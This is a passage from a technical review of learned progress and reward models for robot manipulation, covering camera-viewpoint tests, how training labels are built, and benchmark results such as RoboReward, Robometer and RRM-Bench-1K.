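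The single-camera results better isolate the effect of the rays. With the same images and training budget, adding rays lowered the error by 14–27% on the cube-picking task, and predictions for the same state varied less between cameras. This suggests that the model without rays had partly confused viewpoint with layout. However, the improvement was no larger for unfamiliar camera angles than for familiar ones, and every comparison rests on a single training run. Tu and colleagues did not train a policy on the new scores.

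They also tested three tasks on a real robot, where the average error fell from 0.103 to 0.081. The progress labels in these tests rose steadily with time, with adjustments for clips the researchers had reversed, frozen or rewound. These tests therefore measure how well the model follows the course of a demonstration, and provide little evidence about its use of distance.

### Changes to appearance and changes to layout

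Some studies change only the picture. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score an execution by matching short clips from it to a video of one successful attempt, without a goal sentence. They altered one successful recording of cloth folding by adding glare, a green tint, a black box or a perspective warp. The progress estimate rose almost steadily in all four cases.

The warp is only a partial substitute for moving a camera. It shifts pixels according to their position in the image, regardless of depth, whereas moving a real camera 10 cm sideways shifts an object half a metre away twice as far across the image as an object one metre away. The altered recordings also contain no failures such as an unfolded sleeve, so they test tolerance of visual disturbance but not sensitivity to the cloth's shape. Yang and colleagues expect the method to become less reliable under large changes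 of viewpoint.

In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) filmed the same simulated executions with a second camera. The change of camera altered their reward by 3.2%, compared with 18.5% for ReWiND, an earlier progress reward model. They also shuffled frames to test whether their reward was sensitive to the order of events. On expert videos from Meta-World, shifting the camera changed the reward by 24.3%, about as much as the 22.2% drop from locally shuffling the frames. Shuffling leaves every object where it was in each image, so it cannot replace a test that changes the layout.

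*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses two cameras, one on the gripper and one filming the scene from outside. It trains a small network on image features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and on an embedding of the goal sentence. The network learns to rank pairs of states in the same order as the simulator's own reward, using expert and random behaviour from 24 tasks.

On new executions of the training tasks, the model correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs of states whose rewards differed by 6–70% of the full range. Both states in a pair were seen from the same camera positions, so viewpoint could not explain the ranking, and the score must depend on something that changes with the state. But the arm's position, the object's position and the distance between them often change together, and the overall accuracy does not separate their effects.

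Krack and colleagues report the best camera arrangement and wording for each task but did not compare two cameras with one, so their results don't show how stable the score is across cameras or how much the second view helps. Closing a drawer, which the network had not seen in training, was much harder, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.51. They blame this partly on the simulator's reward for that task, which is nearly all-or-nothing. In one correct execution, the score first fell as the gripper moved away from the drawer, then peaked when the drawer closed. The fall suggests that the score depends partly on how close the gripper is to the drawer.

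| Study | Change of camera | Change of physical layout |
|---|---|---|
| *MARVL* | New viewpoints rendered in a simulator | Only as executions unfold |
| Tu and colleagues | 17 simulated cameras | Successes, recoveries and failures |
| Li and colleagues | Shifted views and a second camera | None in the sensitivity test, which reorders frames |
| Yang and colleagues | Digital warp | None in the perturbation test |
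| Krack and colleagues | Varied in training, fixed within each test pair | Expert and random behaviour |

### Agreement between cameras does not establish depth

Studies of image encoders show that the two tests cannot replace each other, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) found that DINOv2's features encoded depth and surface orientation, but that the models it tested struggled to match points across views. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found nearly the opposite for DINOv2, which matched points well across views but did poorly when probed for the scene's overall three-dimensional structure. The studies used different measures, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

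The same caution applies to rewards, because a model can learn that two pictures show the same drawer without estimating how far open it is. The studies that vary the physical state mostly do so by letting a robot act, which moves the arm as well as the objects. None of them holds the arm still and changes only a distance or the slope of a surface.

To run such a test with the two cubes, a researcher could pause a simulator after the gripper has released the upper cube, place that cube on the table 9 cm behind the other, and score both scenes from the side and from above. The arm, the colours and the number of objects would stay the same. From the side, the model could rely only on the cube's smaller size, the overlap and the shadows, so a consistently lower score there would be evidence that the reward uses depth cues.

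## What training teaches a progress model to notice

A progress model reliably scores a cube lower for being behind another cube instead of on top of it only if its training made that difference matter. People rarely grade robot videos frame by frame. Developers instead compute most labels by rule, and each rule accounts for only some mistakes.

### Labels from elapsed time

The cheapest label comes from the clock. In a successful recording of *T* frames, frame *t* gets the target

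$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

When a progress target depends only on a frame's position in the recording, frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3 whatever it shows. Robometer learns from targets of this kind. Its developers, Liang and colleagues (not the group behind the survey), first had to correct the endpoints, because operators often keep recording after the robot has finished. They watched ten recordings from each source, marked where the task was complete, and typically set the end at 80–95% of the recording.

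Such targets rely on the robot getting closer to its goal over time, which is roughly true of a good demonstration. But a successful recording never shows the cube on the wrong plate, so no label depends on the plate's colour.

Even the instruction can be redundant. If every scene in the training set comes with only one instruction, the image alone determines the label, and a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. This is no longer possible when the same video appears with two instructions and different labels. If the labels are 1 and 0, a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than predict 0.5 for both.

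Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, replace the clock with keyframes. People mark where one sub-task ends and the next begins, and each sub-task gets an equal share of the progress. If grasping a cube takes 80 frames and placing it takes 20, the clock gives 0.8 at the moment of the grasp, while the keyframes give 0.5. The model then learns to predict a signed "hop" *H* between two states. With Φ for the labelled progress, a move from state *p* to state *q* has the hop

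$$H = \frac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} \ \text{(forward)}, \qquad H = \frac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} \ \text{(backward)}$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining distance. Going back from 0.8 to 0.6 is a hop of −0.25. These labels follow the structure of the task better than labels based on elapsed time, but they still come from expert recordings. The model also receives an image of the finished scene, so it could compare the colours, but it doesn't need to when the execution is correct.

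### Labels for mistakes

Large collections of robot video contain mostly successful demonstrations, so developers create many of their failure examples by editing successful ones. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a model learns a different distinction from each kind of edit.

| Label | Distinction it can teach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Early or late in a successful attempt | Anything that never happens in a success |
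| Rewound video | Forward or backward motion | Drops and slips, which happen in forward time |
| Clipped episode | Finished or unfinished | A finished attempt at the wrong place |
| Swapped instruction | Whether sentence and video match | Differences too small for the new sentences to cover |
| Preference | Better or worse by the rater's criterion | The reason for the preference |
| Recorded failure | Success or a failure that really occurred | Failures that the recorded robots did not produce |

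A rewound video plays forward to some point and then backward, and the progress targets fall during the backward part. In a rewound recording of a cube being placed, the gripper returns to the cube, closes on it and carries it away. A real drop looks different because the cube falls while the gripper stays where it was. A model could therefore learn to recognise reversed motion without learning what a dropped cube looks like.

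Clipping stops a successful video early and gives it a lower label. This teaches the model that an approach is not yet a success, but in most clipped videos the arm is also still in mid-movement, so the model may be able to fit the label from the arm's pose alone.

Swapping a video's instruction for a different one is the edit that teaches a progress model to use the instruction. How much the model learns depends on how similar the new instruction is to the original. If the video shows a red cube being put on a blue plate and the new instruction is to close a drawer, the model can detect the mismatch from almost any feature. If the new instruction is "put the green cube on the blue plate", the model has to notice the cube's colour.

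Human preferences can cover qualities that no rule specifies, such as roughness or safety. In RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies on real tasks, people compare two executions without knowing which policy produced which. But if the preferred robot moved the right cup smoothly and the other moved the wrong cup jerkily, the preference fits a reward for either smoothness or choosing the right cup. Recorded failures are similarly ambiguous unless someone notes the cause. The survey mentions one collection, RoboMIND, that records causes for about 5,000 real failures.

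### Value-order correlation and pairwise accuracy

Value-order correlation (VOC), the test of whether scores rise with time, is often computed from ranks. For *n* frames without ties, where *d* is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its place in time,

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four frames with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 have the ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. Two frames are each off by one place, so the VOC is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Robometer uses the Pearson correlation between scores and times instead, which gives 0.83 here. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and Tan and colleagues report 0.953 for their model.

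A score that follows a single task feature can get a high VOC, as can one based on elapsed time. Suppose a robot opens a drawer in ten frames. The score rises from 1 to 6 as the gripper approaches the handle, then stays at 6 while the gripper pulls. The Pearson VOC is 0.92, and it would be the same if the drawer never moved.

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of state pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the state with the higher true reward. Measuring it requires a ground-truth reward, usually from a simulator. Suppose four states have true rewards of 0, 2, 5 and 10, and the model scores them 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50. The model misorders only the states with true rewards of 2 and 5, so it gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. Random guessing would average 50%.

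Because the states can come from failed attempts, this test is harder to pass by tracking only elapsed time. But a model can still do well on it while missing a feature. If 80% of the pairs differ only in how close the gripper is to the handle and 20% only in how far the drawer is open, a score that depends only on the gripper gets 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%.

### Six objectives on one backbone

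Progress models usually differ in data, architecture and training objective at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) varied only the objective. For each objective, they fine-tuned SigLIP2, a pair of image and text encoders similar to CLIP, on the same 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, filmed by three cameras. They held out three tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

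Pairwise accuracy is based on 10,000 pairs of states per task from random and suboptimal attempts, and VOC on 50 expert executions per task. The averages below cover all three tasks, first for each camera separately and then for the mean of the cameras' scores. The last column uses that mean score for the door task alone.

| Objective | Pairwise accuracy | VOC | VOC, door only |
|---|---|---|---|
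| None (untrained SigLIP2) | 46.9% | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| TCN with text | 65.9% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| VIP with text | 58.1% | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| VIP with text and images | 56.1% | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 | 0.07 |

TCN is the time-contrastive method described earlier, here with a sentence as the goal, and R3M adds its original image version. VIP trains embeddings to behave like a value function, in which similarity to the goal stands for the progress made. LIV combines both versions of VIP with a term that matches final images to their sentences. The triplet loss, which Roy and colleagues included as a simple baseline, did best on average. For a sentence **v**, an earlier image **x**ᵢ and a later image **x**ⱼ from the same demonstration, it is

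$$\mathcal L = \sum \max\bigl(0,\; S(\mathbf v,\mathbf x_i) - S(\mathbf v,\mathbf x_j) + \alpha\bigr)$$

*S* is the similarity and α is a margin, unrelated to the α that sets the strength of goal-baseline regularization. With a margin of 0.1 and similarities of 0.30 for the earlier image and 0.35 for the later one, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero once the later image's similarity is 0.1 higher than the earlier one's.

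The loss uses one sentence and two images from the same attempt, so it only compares earlier moments with later ones. Suppose all instruction embeddings share a component **u**, and image embeddings contain more of **u** as a gripper approaches any object. The loss can then be zero for every demonstration, even though the score would rise just as much if the gripper approached the wrong object. The TCN objective with text partly prevents this because it also pushes images from other demonstrations away from the sentence.

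Both tests compare states under a fixed instruction, so they would not reveal whether a model can tell one instruction from another. The triplet loss's lead of 2.5 percentage points over R3M is therefore evidence about how well it tracks progress within a task. It does not show that the triplet loss is the better choice for a robot that has to pick the right cube out of several.

Opening a door had a low VOC under every objective. With the triplet loss, VOC was 0.07 for the door, 0.95 for the button and 0.90 for the drawer. Roy and colleagues conclude that multi-step tasks need better-adapted methods, since the robot has to reach the handle and then manipulate the door. But their drawer task has the same two stages, so having two stages can't be the whole explanation. Pairwise accuracy was 65% on the door, close to the 67% on the drawer, so the score must contain some information about the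 door task even though it doesn't rise steadily during a correct execution.

The door result shows that a score can rank mixed attempts better than chance and still be nearly useless for tracking progress through a good one. Neither the door result nor the drawer result shows whether the model combines features such as the gripper's position and the door's angle. In the drawer task, a score based on the gripper's approach alone could reach a similar VOC. A test could hold the gripper at the handle while changing the door's angle, then fix the door and move the gripper.

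### RoboReward's edited instructions

RoboReward, the model that grades a finished execution from 1 to 5, gets most of its negative examples from swapped instructions and clipped videos. Lee and colleagues begin with a successful recording, which counts as a 5, and generate new instructions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans ways in which the same video could fall short, ordered from 1 to 4.
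3. A smaller language model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set against the video and the grading rules, and rejects inconsistent ones.

For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" would get partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. The instruction "clean the pot on the stove" would get a score of 1.

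The grading rules determine how much each feature counts. A 4 means one minor requirement is missing, while a 3 means the robot made good progress but broke one or more major requirements. The rules list a wrong spatial relation as a major mistake, so putting the right cube on the wrong plate would get a 3. The labels therefore include the same kind of partial credit as the additive table.

The rules are less consistent about wrong objects. They use handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, but elsewhere list wrong object identity among the mistakes that deserve a 3. The checking prompt also tells GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the object named in the instruction does not match the one in the video. Applying this instruction strictly would discard many of the examples that could teach RoboReward to penalise wrong-object failures.

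The finished collection has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples, and a person checked each test example. The test set, RoboRewardBench, scores models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct grade. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier except their own.

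| Rank | Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

An average error doesn't show whether a model makes many small mistakes or a few large ones. A model that is off by one grade in 80% of cases has an average error of 0.8, and so does a model that is right in 80% of cases and gives a 5 instead of a 1 in the rest. The second model would be riskier for training a policy, since the policy could learn to produce the cases that the model overrates. The average error also varies with the source of the videos. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

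Lee and colleagues then retrained the 4B model without some of the edits. The last column covers only RoboArena, whose failures are real.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The edits cut the error sharply on the whole benchmark but made no real difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RoboArena's failures coming from a single robot platform, which the model had already seen in training. But the rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same editing process as the training data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that process. It is still unclear how well the edits prepare a model for real failures on a new robot.

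Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots, sometimes gave attempts the wrong grade. It gave a 5 to an attempt to open a drawer even though the drawer stayed closed, and a 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer. It also gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the last frame showed the monkey still in the air above the towel.

Lee and colleagues also asked the model to describe these videos. It named the objects correctly but wrongly described a firm grasp on the closed drawer, left out the successful pull, and described the monkey as resting on the towel. These errors concern contact, the drawer's position and a spatial relation. However, the descriptions answered a separate prompt, so they may not reveal how the model arrived at the grade, and three chosen examples can't show how common such errors are.

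### Robometer's comparisons between executions

Labels based on time are hard to extend to failures, because nobody knows what progress to assign to frame 30 of an attempt that goes wrong. It is much easier to say that a success is better than a failure. Liang and colleagues therefore train Robometer on comparisons as well as on progress. Each comparison consists of an instruction and two videos, and they build these in three ways:

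- Two attempts at the same instruction, of which one went better.
- Two videos of different tasks, where only one matches the instruction. The mismatched video has a progress target of 0 throughout.
- A recording and a rewound version of it.

To limit shortcuts, both videos have eight frames, so the model can't infer the answer from their length, and half of the different-task pairs come from the same collection, so the model is less likely to infer it from the background.

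To test the model on new scenes, Liang and colleagues recorded failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same tasks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's final scores ranked these attempts. τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If a failed, a suboptimal and a successful attempt score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 1/3.

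| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column is the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts. The model trained only on progress had nearly the same VOC as the full model but ranked only about two in three pairs correctly. It had learned to follow the course of an attempt but not much about whether the attempt met the goal. In a smaller simulated experiment, adding comparisons lowered VOC from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74, so a developer choosing by VOC would have picked the model that ranked attempts less accurately.

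Removing only the rewound videos lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.48. Removing only the different-task pairs lowered it to 0.56, and removing only the suboptimal attempts lowered it to 0.59. This ordering probably understates the value of the different-task pairs, because the ranking test compares attempts at the same instruction.

In a separate test, Robometer compared videos of two different tasks and selected the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in the object, the destination and the movement, so recognising any one of these may be enough to select the right video. Although the result is good evidence that the model uses the instruction, it is weak evidence that the model checks every condition.

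On the same new scenes, RoboReward 4B had a VOC of 0.88 and a τ of 0.50. Both models start from versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, its τ was 0.55. The larger data set, with its many recorded failures, accounts for more of Robometer's improvement over RoboReward than the change of method does.

Their most direct evidence about a missing feature comes from a real robot that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. While training one policy with each reward model, they counted the model's correct and false detections of success.

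| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the robot had moved some object other than the bowl. In another task, it gave a 5 when the robot dropped a corn cob near a pot instead of in it. The first error concerns which object moved and the second concerns where the object ended up, and both are consistent with the gaps in RoboReward's labels.

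The comparison is not entirely even, because the two models graded different videos, each from a different policy. Lee and colleagues also trained RoboReward to grade finished episodes, but here it had to decide during an episode whether to stop. Repeated checks make a mistake more likely. A model that wrongly gives full marks on 2% of checks would end 45% of failed episodes early if it checked 30 times and its errors were independent. Frequent checking could therefore explain some of the errors, but not why they so often involved the wrong object.

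## Comparing executions that differ in one condition

By checking RoboReward's scores during a training run, researchers discovered that it gave full marks for moving the wrong object. Contrast tests are designed to find such errors. Each test pairs an execution that deserves credit with a similar-looking one that breaks a single condition, and the evaluator must score the first higher to pass.

Suppose a robot has to wipe a stain off a table, and two videos show the rag making the same movements, but the stain disappears in only one. A score that depends only on the arm's motion, the elapsed time or a general resemblance to successful videos will be about the same for both. To separate them reliably, a score must depend on the stain.

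The test specifies which video should score higher, but not by how much. This makes it suitable for comparing models that use different scales, since the steps of a task have no natural values. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yuheng* that touching a drawer might count as 20% of closing it under one scheme and 60% under another.

### How RRM-Bench-1K labels an execution

RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026, applies contrast tests to real robots. It contains 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks and films them with up to three cameras, so nobody staged the failures. Most executions appear in several videos, filmed by different cameras or paired with a narrower instruction, and the published counts imply fewer than 220 separate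 executions.

The labels record the state of the task at each moment. For each task, the researchers first list the conditions that earn credit, such as the right object, destination or order, and decide when that credit lapses. Annotators then mark each completion, failed attempt and loss in the video. A program combines the conditions and events into a score over time.

In one execution, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds. The task-state label drops to 0 because no book is where it should be, while a label that added up completed actions would still end at 0.25. The two kinds of label end at different values in 73 executions.

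The benchmark groups its contrasts into four suites:

| Suite | Deserves credit | Looks similar but does not |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The motion has its effect | The robot presses a switch that does not flip |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The right object reaches the right place in the right order | A wrong object or destination, a missed item or a broken order |
| Persistence/Reversal | An achieved condition still holds | The robot achieves the condition and later undoes it |
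| Visibility | The camera shows the decisive moment | Another camera misses that moment in the same execution |

In the Visibility suite, the task is in the same state in both videos, but one gives a poor view of it. The evaluator should report that it cannot judge the poor view, or at least become less certain. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of their 27 evaluators handles all four suites.

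### Final scores and false credit

The best evaluators are good at ranking whole executions by their final scores. In 28 tasks, some executions completed more of the task than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete execution the highest final score in 85% of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to grade robot videos, did so in 75%. A random choice would be right 44% of the time.

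The scores are also useful for filtering data. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of executions that Robometer scored highest, all of those executions were complete successes, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for random selection.

They measure how often an evaluator overrates failures by comparing each failed execution in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites with the complete successes on the same task. False credit is the share of failures whose final score reaches the median final score of the successes. If three successes end at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.8, so a failure that ends at 0.85 counts as false credit, but one that ends at 0.75 does not, even though it scores higher than one of the successes.

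| Evaluator | False credit | Falling F1 | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.252 | 0.915 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.366 | 0.898 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.214 | 0.832 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.354 | 0.929 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.272 | 0.695 |
| TOPReward | 56% | 0.182 | 0.379 |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 0.169 | 0.414 |

The false-credit figures come from 34 failures, so 3% is one execution and 9% is three. The order of the top four evaluators therefore means little, but the gap between them and the bottom three is too large to be chance. The figures also combine missing effects with broken constraints, so they don't show which kind of failure an evaluator overrates.

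### Falls in the score during an execution

A reward that guides a robot from moment to moment also has to fall when the robot makes things worse. To test this, Liang and colleagues sample each video once per second and check the direction of the score wherever the task-state label changes. Of 17,381 such changes, 1,702 are falls. Precision *P* is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall *R* is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts. Falling F1 combines them:

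$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An evaluator that always predicts a rise is right 90% of the time but has a falling F1 of 0. One that always predicts a fall has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, so its falling F1 is about 0.18. The researchers tested 18 specialised evaluators this way with a single camera. Their falling F1 scores range from 0.07 to 0.27, so some do no better than always predicting a fall.

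About half of the falls depend on a labelling convention. The label gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails, which accounts for 863 of the falls. A model that gives no credit until the object is in place has nothing to withdraw, and the test counts its unchanged score as a miss. The other falls follow more definite events:

| Event before the fall | Falls |
|---|---|
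| A drop or a failed release | 704 |
| The loss of an achieved condition | 66 |
| A placement at the wrong destination | 54 |
| An action that finishes without its effect | 15 |

An evaluator that predicts a fall at random 30% of the time will catch about 30% of the falls in every row. Recall for one type of event is therefore informative only when compared with the evaluator's overall rate of predicting falls.

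By this measure, wrong placements are the hardest case for the general-purpose VLMs. The VLMs' recall on them was at most 4 percentage points above their overall rate, compared with 10–36 points for drops and failed releases. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model, VLAC-2B, did best on wrong placements, at 19 points above their overall rates, but no specialised evaluator detected more than half of them. With 54 falls, the standard error of a recall figure is about 6 points, so the VLMs' small lead could be chance. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction, whereas a dropped object looks like a setback in any task.

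Lost achievements were easier to detect. Robometer recalled 55% of them, 40 percentage points above its overall rate. VLAC-Cut, which has the best falling F1 of the single-camera specialised models, recalled only 15%. But all 66 of these falls come from seven executions, so a few unusual scenes could change the comparison.

### A product in the wrong basket

One execution from the constraint suite shows how differently evaluators score the same mistake. The robot carries a product to the wrong basket and releases it, so the task-state label returns to 0. Liang and colleagues plot nine evaluators' scores for the wrist-camera video.

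| Evaluator | Score after the release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Keeps rising, up to full progress |
| GPT-6 Luna | Keeps rising |
| VLAC-Cut | Ends near 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder, PRIMO-R1, ProcVLM, SOLE-R1 and two Robo-Dopamine models | Several dip at the release and rise again; none ends near 0 |

The brief dips could be a response to the gripper opening rather than to the basket. To test this, one could score the same video with an instruction that names the basket where the product ended up. If the curve stays the same, the score does not depend on the destination. One should also check that the wrist camera shows enough to tell the baskets apart.

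VLAC-Cut scores this case correctly, but it gave half of the failures in the false-credit test as much credit as a typical success. Its final score was also higher after the robot knocked over the bookshelf than its score before. One correctly scored execution is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator checks destinations in general.

### A control that reads only the clock

Liang and colleagues include a control whose score is the share of the video that has elapsed. As expected, its VOC on successful executions is 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, but its falling F1 is 0. Because it gives every execution the same final score, its false credit would be 100%.

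RoboReward-4B shows a similar gap, with a VOC of 0.807 and a falling F1 of 0.072. This is partly because it has only five grades, so its output stays the same on 73% of the changes in the task-state label, and the test counts each of these as a miss. It also detected none of the 66 falls that followed a lost achievement. It can still filter finished executions well, since that requires only ranking them.

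The other evaluators do more than track elapsed time. On 131 executions that went backwards at some point or ended incomplete, 17 of the 27 evaluators correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with task state in most cases. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

Playing a successful video forward and then backward separates progress from elapsed time more clearly, because the scores should rise and then fall. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the scores follow this pattern. A score that tracked only elapsed time would get 1 for the forward half and −1 for the backward half, averaging 0. The 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 on ordinary successful videos but 0.25 on this test. Robometer, whose training included rewound videos, had 0.86 on ordinary videos and 0.89 on this test.

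### Pair and sequence queries

The results for general-purpose VLMs also depend on the form of the query. In a Pair query, the model receives two frames one second apart and must answer +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal or −1 if it is farther away. In a Sequence query, it receives all the sampled frames in order and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100. The sign of the difference between neighbouring scores then gives the direction of change.

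| Model | Query | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 |

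For all seven VLMs that Liang and colleagues tested, sequence queries raised precision and lowered recall. The type of query also changes the ranking, since Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Opus 5.5 with pairs but loses to it with sequences. A claim that one of these models detects setbacks better than the other therefore has to specify the prompt.

The two queries differ in several ways at once, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. A Sequence query provides more context and lets the model give equal scores, which the test counts as misses. A Pair query forces a choice. The Sequence query also includes frames from later in the video, so it can grade a recording, but in this form it could not provide a reward while the robot is still moving.

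*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found the same trade-off on its benchmark, RoboPulse++, which has 2,244 intervals that people labelled as rising or falling. Switching Gemini 3.1 Pro from pairs to sequences raised its precision on falling intervals from 0.50 to 0.81 but lowered its recall from 0.29 to 0.07. Context can matter when a fall makes sense only in light of earlier events. In those cases, Robometer, which receives many frames, correctly judged about 90% of the falls, compared with 41% for a Robo-Dopamine model that compares two states. Over the whole benchmark, however, Robo-Dopamine had the higher F1 on falling intervals, at 0.61 against 0.50.

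Extra text in the prompt may also influence the model's judgment. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) tests this by keeping the frames fixed and adding one sentence from a supposed execution log. The sentence claims progress, claims a setback, or neutrally describes how the frames were recorded. Subtracting the neutral sentence's effect separates the effect of the claim from the effect of adding text.

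### When the camera misses the decisive moment

For the Visibility suite, Liang and colleagues compare a clear view with a poor view of the same moments. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, was lower with the poor view for 24 of the 26 evaluators with a single-camera score curve, by up to 0.129.

In one successful execution, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the front camera's video a final score of 1.00 but gave the wrist camera's video 0.04, because it didn't show the opener going into the drawer. The low score looks the same as a failure's. If it were used as a reward, the policy would lose credit for correct behaviour whenever the camera was badly placed.

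The benchmark also has 22 videos that show no evidence of the task. With Pair queries, six of the seven VLMs still predicted a rise on 55–99% of the changes. With Sequence queries, the VLMs' scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible, although the direction test counts it as an error.

None of the evaluators could report that the evidence was missing. For the VLMs, this was a limit of the test, because the Pair prompt required them to choose a direction even when the images were ambiguous, and neither prompt offered "cannot tell" as an answer. The result shows that these scores are unsafe to use without a separate check of the camera view, but a VLM might still recognise the problem if the prompt included an option to report it.

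More cameras can supply the missing evidence. With Pair queries, using three synchronised views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727. This was 0.048 higher than a majority vote over its answers for the separate views, so the model benefited from combining them.

### Changing the instruction and recovering from errors

Another test keeps the video fixed and changes one part of the instruction. In RoboValue, which covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, Liu and colleagues take successful executions and change the object, action, placement or another constraint in the instruction. The evaluator passes if its score rises more during the execution with the original instruction than with the altered one.

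| Model | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 81% | 95% | 88% | 99% | 70% |
| RynnValue-4B | 79% | 93% | 87% | 76% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 94% | 87% | 91% | 47% |
| Robometer | 54% | 85% | 71% | 72% | 29% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 9% | 20% | 10% | 14% | 1% |

A model that assigned gains at random would win 50% of the single comparisons and beat all four altered instructions 20% of the time. Robometer is therefore barely above chance on objects. Robo-Dopamine's results are far below chance because its scores usually tied, and ties count as losses. Its score seems to depend mostly on the task demonstration it also receives.

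In a related test from RRM-Bench-1K, models score the same moment against two instructions, one for a finished part of the task and one for the unfinished whole. The finished part should score higher. With Sequence queries, the VLMs scored it higher in 68–90% of 322 comparisons, but the Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29–38%. This too suggests that Robo-Dopamine's score depends only weakly on the instruction.

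The general-purpose VLMs do well on placement in RoboValue but fail to detect wrong placements in RRM-Bench-1K. These results don't necessarily conflict, because RoboValue measures the total gain over a successful execution, while RRM-Bench-1K requires the score to fall within the second in which the robot makes its mistake. A VLM's scores may reflect the destination over a whole execution and still reward any placement at the moment it happens.

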